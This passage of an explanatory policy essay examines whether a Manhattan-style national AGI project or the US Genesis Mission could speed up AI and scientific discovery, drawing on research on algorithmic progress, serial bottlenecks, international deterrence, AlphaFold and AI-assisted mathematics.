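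The US government may have the legal power to do this. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that using these powers might in effect ban large training runs outside the project, although experts dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts. US priority orders also only change who gets chips first, and they cannot force a factory in Taiwan to make more.

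A government could also improve security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing a model. Better security could preserve an American lead over rivals that would otherwise copy the results, though it would not speed up American research.

Merging the companies could reduce the number of approaches being tried in parallel, and parallel approaches helped the Manhattan Project. Suppose that each of four companies has an independent 30% chance of finding a necessary idea in the next two years. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. If a merged project pursued only two approaches, each with an independent 40% chance, the chance would fall to 64%. Managers could avoid this by keeping rival teams, as Groves did, but they would have to resist pressure to stop work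 that looked like duplication.

Recruitment would be another difficulty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine the project as a guarded compound in the desert, and observe that many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. A secret military project might refuse to admit them, and some American researchers would not want to live in such a compound. The Commission's proposal to pay existing companies would avoid much of these problems, but would do less to pool the companies' work.

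Some people who study a national project are more interested in safety than in speed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list central control over safeguards and reduced spread of dangerous models among its advantages. They still oppose the project because they think it would carry high risks of war and of losing control of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to start one, but suggests that it should have clear rules for pausing and a board that can block the training of new models. Such checks would take time, so a project that adopted them would lose some of the speed its supporters want.

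### Can money buy the missing ideas?

Progress in AI comes from better methods as well as more computing power, because better methods let researchers reach the same performance with less computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. A crash programme that only bought chips faster would not speed up this improvement in methods, unless more computing also helps researchers find better ones.

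Studies disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models and estimated how much computing power each had required to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, which many universities could afford. This suggests that a large part of algorithmic progress depends on people having good ideas.

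*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, gives more weight to computing. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested the main improvements on small models and added results from other studies, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the model, above all the transformer. A researcher with a few chips might invent such a method, see only a small benefit, and reasonably give it up.

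These findings are compatible if many ideas take few resources to invent but many to prove. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu asked a related question, whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. They used data from four AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable ways of setting up the calculation. One implied that researchers could largely replace computing, and the other that the two were useful only together, so adding either one alone soon stopped helping.

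Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks ideas have become scarce again. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, noting that neither AlexNet nor the transformer had needed the largest computers of its day. His company has less computing power than its main rivals, so he has an interest in being right. The history of neural networks supports his view of where ideas come from, but AI has improved quickly since he spoke, so the scarcity has not yet caused an obvious slowdown.

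If he is right about the scarcity, a crash programme could still pay to test many promising methods on large models, but it could do little to find an idea that nobody had thought to look for.

### AI that helps to build AI

Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that hiring twice as many researchers does not bring twice as many discoveries. Besides hiring people, companies can now fund new ideas by paying for computing to run AI systems that do research.

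There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had access to internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

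Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions, whereas some of the hardest parts of research involve deciding what to work on. But METR saw far more than outsiders usually do, and its result fits other tests in which AI systems chose useful experiments when feedback was quick.

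This acceleration affects the case for a crash programme in two ways. More computing would now allow for more AI researchers as well as larger models, so it might bring better methods sooner than it would have in 2020. But faster progress also makes any fixed head start less valuable. If a project gained what used to be two years of progress, and progress is now twice as fast, companies would reach the same point without it in about one year.

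### Steps that can't happen at the same time

Some work has to happen in order, however much money is available. Before a company trains a very large model, it usually trains smaller ones to find out what might go wrong. Berg and Ho think this is partly why GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in 2025, took longer and more effort than expected. They doubt a project could increase training compute a thousandfold in one jump, because researchers would have to solve new problems at each size.

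A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the work would normally take T years, a share s of it has to happen in sequence, and a crash programme does the rest k times as fast, the total time is:

T × (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Suppose AGI is five years away, 40% of the work has to happen in sequence, and a project does everything else ten times as fast. The project would take 5 × (0.4 + 0.06), or 2.3 years. Even if unlimited money made everything else instant, it would still take two years. If 70% of the work had to happen in sequence, the original project would take more than three and a half years. Nobody has measured how much AI work has to happen in sequence, and the share could change as AI systems take over more of the research.

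A recent delay hints at how much one large training run matters. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

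The estimated setback of two or three days is only about 6% of the six-week delay. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during those weeks, and researchers can use such time to prepare a better training run. If the estimate is about right, starting one company's large run six weeks early would probably also gain only a few days. But the estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check, and it covers only a short change at one company. A national project that redirected most of the country's chips and researchers for several years could have a much larger effect.

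### Would rivals allow it?

These estimates assume that other countries do nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the main mistake in the Commission's proposal. They argue that if the United States openly tried to build superintelligence first, China would try to stop the project, because it would have reason to fear that American success might leave it at America's mercy, or that the Americans might fail and lose control of their own system.

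A rival could undermine a Manhattan-style AI project in several ways. From least to most aggressive, it could steal information, secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, attack a data centre's cooling system through the internet, or bomb the building. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a careful saboteur might escape notice. Putting the computers underground would make construction take three to five times as long, which would defeat the purpose of a crash programme, and it would not keep out spies or hackers.

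Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that each power can already sabotage its rivals' AI projects, and that this threat discourages any attempt at dominance. If they are right, a national project might reach AGI later than private companies would have, because it would be a more obvious target.

Supporters have several replies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China will compete in any case, and that private companies' security is too weak to stop it from stealing their work. On this view, the government should take charge before the most valuable secrets leak, and a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down near the end to make its systems safe. Supporters can also argue that the threat to bomb an American data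 centre is less credible than it sounds, because doing so would risk war with a nuclear power. They can add that leaving AI to companies will not remove the danger if large private projects already alarm China.

The last reply has some merit, because Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. But a government openly racing for dominance would probably alarm China more than companies selling products do. Barnett and Scher add that deterrence by sabotage would work only if each country could see what the other was doing and was able to disrupt it, and both conditions may change.

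The history of the atomic bomb suggests that secrecy may not preserve a lead. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Spies later supplied the details. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would let the main ideas out, so rival AI teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for work on safety.

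Levin and Maas expected the same pressure to affect both sides. Once one government believes it can sprint to AGI, it will assume the other can too, and may start early to avoid coming second. Suppose an American project brought AGI forward by two years, and the Chinese response brought China's AGI forward by eighteen months. The United States would have added six months to its lead, and everyone would have two years less to learn how to control the first AGI.

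## Can a national programme use AI to speed up discovery in other sciences?

A government can also use existing AI to speed up research in physics, medicine and other fields. The United States began trying to do this on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. In the order he called the race to lead in AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. The mission's central aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

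The Department of Energy leads the mission under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. Apart from the urgency, the mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project. It has 33 goals, which the department calls challenges, in areas such as fusion, new materials and medicine. The order gave the department 270 days to show that it could make progress on at least one of them, but did not set a budget.

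### Where the money goes

In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Companies and other partners have promised another $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. Even if the agencies spent the $5 billion in one year, it would be about 0.016% of American output, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak. Agarwal, in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE's First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*, reports that the source of the $5 billion is unclear.

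The department chose most of its projects through a competition that opened in March 2026 and drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. According to MIT's summary of the department's briefing for applicants, *DOE Genesis Webinar AI Summary* (2026), reviewers were to consider how new the science was, how much AI could help, how well the project fitted the department's work, and how strong the team was. In July the department selected 278 projects, or about one for every eighteen submissions. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87.

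Nearly all of these are Phase I projects, which receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI can improve a particular kind of research. Successful teams can apply for a Phase II award of $6 million to $15 million over three years. In October the department added six Phase I projects and twelve Phase II projects, bringing its count to 297. If they all go ahead, these projects will cost roughly $360 million to $430 million, so most of the $5 billion must be for other things, such as later awards, datasets and research facilities.

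The Department of Energy can stop a Phase I project after six months, when officials make a "go/no go" decision on whether it may advance, according to the department's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). Like DARPA's practice of ending projects quickly, this is poorly suited to research that takes longer to show results. Six months may be enough to test a computer model of the electricity grid, but it is too short to find out whether a new crop survives a drought.

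### The first year

By its first anniversary, in November 2026, the mission had mostly gathered people and equipment. The main achievements listed in the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) are 297 projects at 369 institutions, the participation of 20 federal agencies, promises from partners, and a new supercomputer called Lux. Its two example projects had barely begun. One, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours. The other, Prometheus, received the largest award, $60 million over three years, to apply AI to nuclear power.

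There is not yet any evidence that the Genesis Mission has made American science more productive, but it is too early to call it a failure. The department had selected the first large group of projects only four months before, and none had reached its six-month decision. The Manhattan Project did not have a bomb after a year either, although by then it had produced a chain reaction.

### Is it taking money from other research?

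At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and a physicist, complained of a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research programmes. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, replied that the mission takes nothing from them because its AI tools are useful in every field (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). In an interview for the mission's first anniversary, Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

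Wright's reply does not settle the matter, because a tool can be useful to every scientist even if its funding comes out of some scientists' grants. At the same hearing, he defended a proposed 54% cut to the department's biological and environmental research as moving money to where it would do the most good, and gave the mission's better hurricane forecasts as an example. This sounds much like what Foster complained about.

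The president also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. The cut would be nearly as large as all the federal commitments to Genesis, though those may cover several years. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the new money but worried about this cut. Ramzanali pointed out that the foundation had paid for decades of research that led to today's AI.

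These cuts were only proposals, however, and Congress decides what agencies can spend. Senate appropriators wanted a modest increase for the foundation instead. Gil has also asked Congress for more research money, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The proposals don't prove that Genesis caused the cuts, since an administration might want to shrink these agencies anyway.

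### How could anyone measure a doubling?

Doubling productivity in ten years means raising it by about 7% a year. When a Republican congressman asked Wright how he would measure this, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country gets $2 trillion worth of research advances from the roughly $1 trillion it spends on research each year.

The second idea is hard to use because nobody knows how to put a price on a year's discoveries. The number of papers would be a poor substitute, since AI makes papers much easier to write. Results per dollar can also rise while scientists discover less. If research spending fell by half and results fell by 40%, results per dollar would rise by 20%.

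Gil has suggested more specific goals, including quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil* reports him saying that success would mean 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within three to five years, or at least ten a year. People would disagree about which breakthroughs were comparable, and the value of some breakthroughs takes decades to become clear.

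It would be easier to choose one measure for each field before the work starts, as the Human Genome Project did with cost per letter of DNA. Prometheus, for example, aims to halve the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

Even a clear improvement might not be due to Genesis, because scientists can buy AI tools without it. The department could check this by comparing teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed one, as Howell and colleagues did with Air Force awards. The department rejected thousands of applications, so it should have plenty of teams to compare.

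### What AlphaFold needed first

AlphaFold shows what AI can do for another science and how much has to exist beforehand. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted shapes from the chains of amino acids almost as accurately as experiments. Researchers have since used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, almost every one known, though some of the predictions are wrong.

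AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a free public collection of protein shapes that scientists began building in the 1970s. They took about 50 years to collect 200,000. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, experts estimate that recreating the collection would cost $15 billion. That is three times the total federal commitments to Genesis.

AlphaFold also used the amino acid sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other, because otherwise they would no longer fit together. Pairs that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other. This method required millions of sequences, which biologists had collected by reading DNA. Reading DNA had become far cheaper since the Human Genome Project.

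Researchers also had a reliable way to tell whether they were improving. Since 1994, a regular contest called CASP has asked teams to predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. A program cannot do well just by memorising the data bank, because the answers are not in it. CASP scores a prediction by the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and takes the average:

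score = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) ÷ 4

For example, if the four percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 92.5. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

DeepMind built AlphaFold in about four years, but a crash programme with the same goal in 2000 would almost certainly have failed. The Protein Data Bank then held fewer than 15,000 protein shapes, and nobody had chips fast enough to train such a large network. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, Gil similarly says that his own programme could not have succeeded 10 or 15 years ago.

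Few other sciences have anything like the Protein Data Bank. Companies own much of the data in chemistry, and what academics share is often inconsistent. Scientists also get little credit for building a dataset, and the benefits go mostly to other people, so the case for spending public money on datasets is much the same as for basic research. Renaissance Philanthropy says researchers tend to think only of datasets they could build with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million. Most Genesis awards are about that size, so they are unlikely to change this habit.

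Some of the larger awards could help. One of October's Phase II projects, led by the University of California San Diego, will make the database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI can learn from it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). RNA, like protein, folds into shapes that affect what it does. A programme can also pay to make data cheaper to collect, as the US National Institutes of Health did when it aimed to cut the cost of reading a human genome to $1,000.

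A dataset can be much cheaper when the problem is narrow. In 2023 the Vesuvius Challenge published detailed X-ray scans of papyrus scrolls burned in a volcanic eruption in AD 79, and offered more than $1 million in prizes for reading them. The scrolls fall apart when unrolled. Three winners trained AI models that read over 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of one scroll.

### Why mathematics moved first

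AI's most impressive scientific results so far have been in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where it needed no new experimental data. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is an infinite sum:

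ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that every other number at which it equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

This matters because the zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from the prediction of a smooth formula. The formula predicts about 50,849,235 primes below one billion, which is 1,701 more than the actual 50,847,534. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one billion can't be more than about 26,000, and a similar limit applies to all larger numbers. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and all of those now hold without the assumption.

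In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A company might want to find one to connect a group of towns with as little cable as possible. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices, and runs in linear time, so doubling the number of possible links roughly doubles the work. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In the 1990s they found a linear-time algorithm that used random choices, and later a deterministic one that was very slightly slower than linear. The new algorithm settles an old theoretical question, but will probably make little difference to companies laying cable.

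The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they checked, simplified and clarified the proof. Aaronson thinks this use of AI has become standard in his field. He also wrote that month about an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu, which determined how powerful a certain kind of two-message quantum proof is. He thought it would have been a top result in 2025, but he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared.

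AI probably succeeded early in these fields because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. If the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step. An AI can therefore try thousands of approaches, discard the ones that fail, and learn from the ones that work, without a laboratory. Famous problems are also already stated precisely, so the AI does not have to decide what to work on. Software has some of the same advantages, which helps explain why AI has also sped up AI research.

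But people still have to understand the results and decide which ones matter. If AI produces good proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, reading will become the slow part of the work. Aaronson's experience with Liu's paper suggests this may already be happening.

These results are weak evidence for a national programme, because OpenAI sells access to Astra and computer scientists could use it without government help. A programme is more likely to make a difference in fields that need expensive data or equipment that companies have little reason to share.

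### When thinking is not the slow part

In most sciences, researchers have to build equipment, run experiments and wait for results, besides thinking. As in a crash programme for AGI, the steps that nobody can hurry limit how much the whole project speeds up. Suppose thinking takes 30% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 70% + 3%, or 73%, of its original time, so it runs about 1.4 times faster. The table shows the result for other shares of thinking time.

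| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work is 10 times faster | That work is 100 times faster | That work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

To make a typical project twice as fast, AI would therefore have to speed up at least half the work. Gil has predicted that scientific research could become a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). To speed up a single project that much, AI would have to remove at least 99% of the time it takes. This may be realistic for some calculations, but not for a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

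The calculation assumes that researchers still run the same experiments, which is too pessimistic because better thinking can make some of them unnecessary. If AI also let the team in the first example skip half of its experiments, the project would take 38% of its original time (35% for experiments and 3% for the rest), making it about 2.6 times faster. AlphaFold helps biologists in this way when its prediction of a protein's shape is good enough that they don't need to determine the shape by experiment.

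In drug development, AI could help more by choosing better candidates than by finding them faster. Suppose a company spends four years finding a possible drug and eight years testing it. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. But most drugs that enter human trials fail. If better choices raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

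A programme can also try to speed up the experiments themselves. In June 2026, the United States and Japan agreed to a $1 billion research partnership under Genesis. The partnership's first project is to develop laboratories in which AI and robots do the experiments. Robots can work all night and test many samples at once, which should help in chemistry and materials science. They will help less in fusion, where one experiment may need a reactor that takes a decade to build. One Genesis project is instead building a detailed computer simulation of SPARC, a fusion machine from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, to find better ways of running it. Engineers will still have to check the simulation against the real machine.
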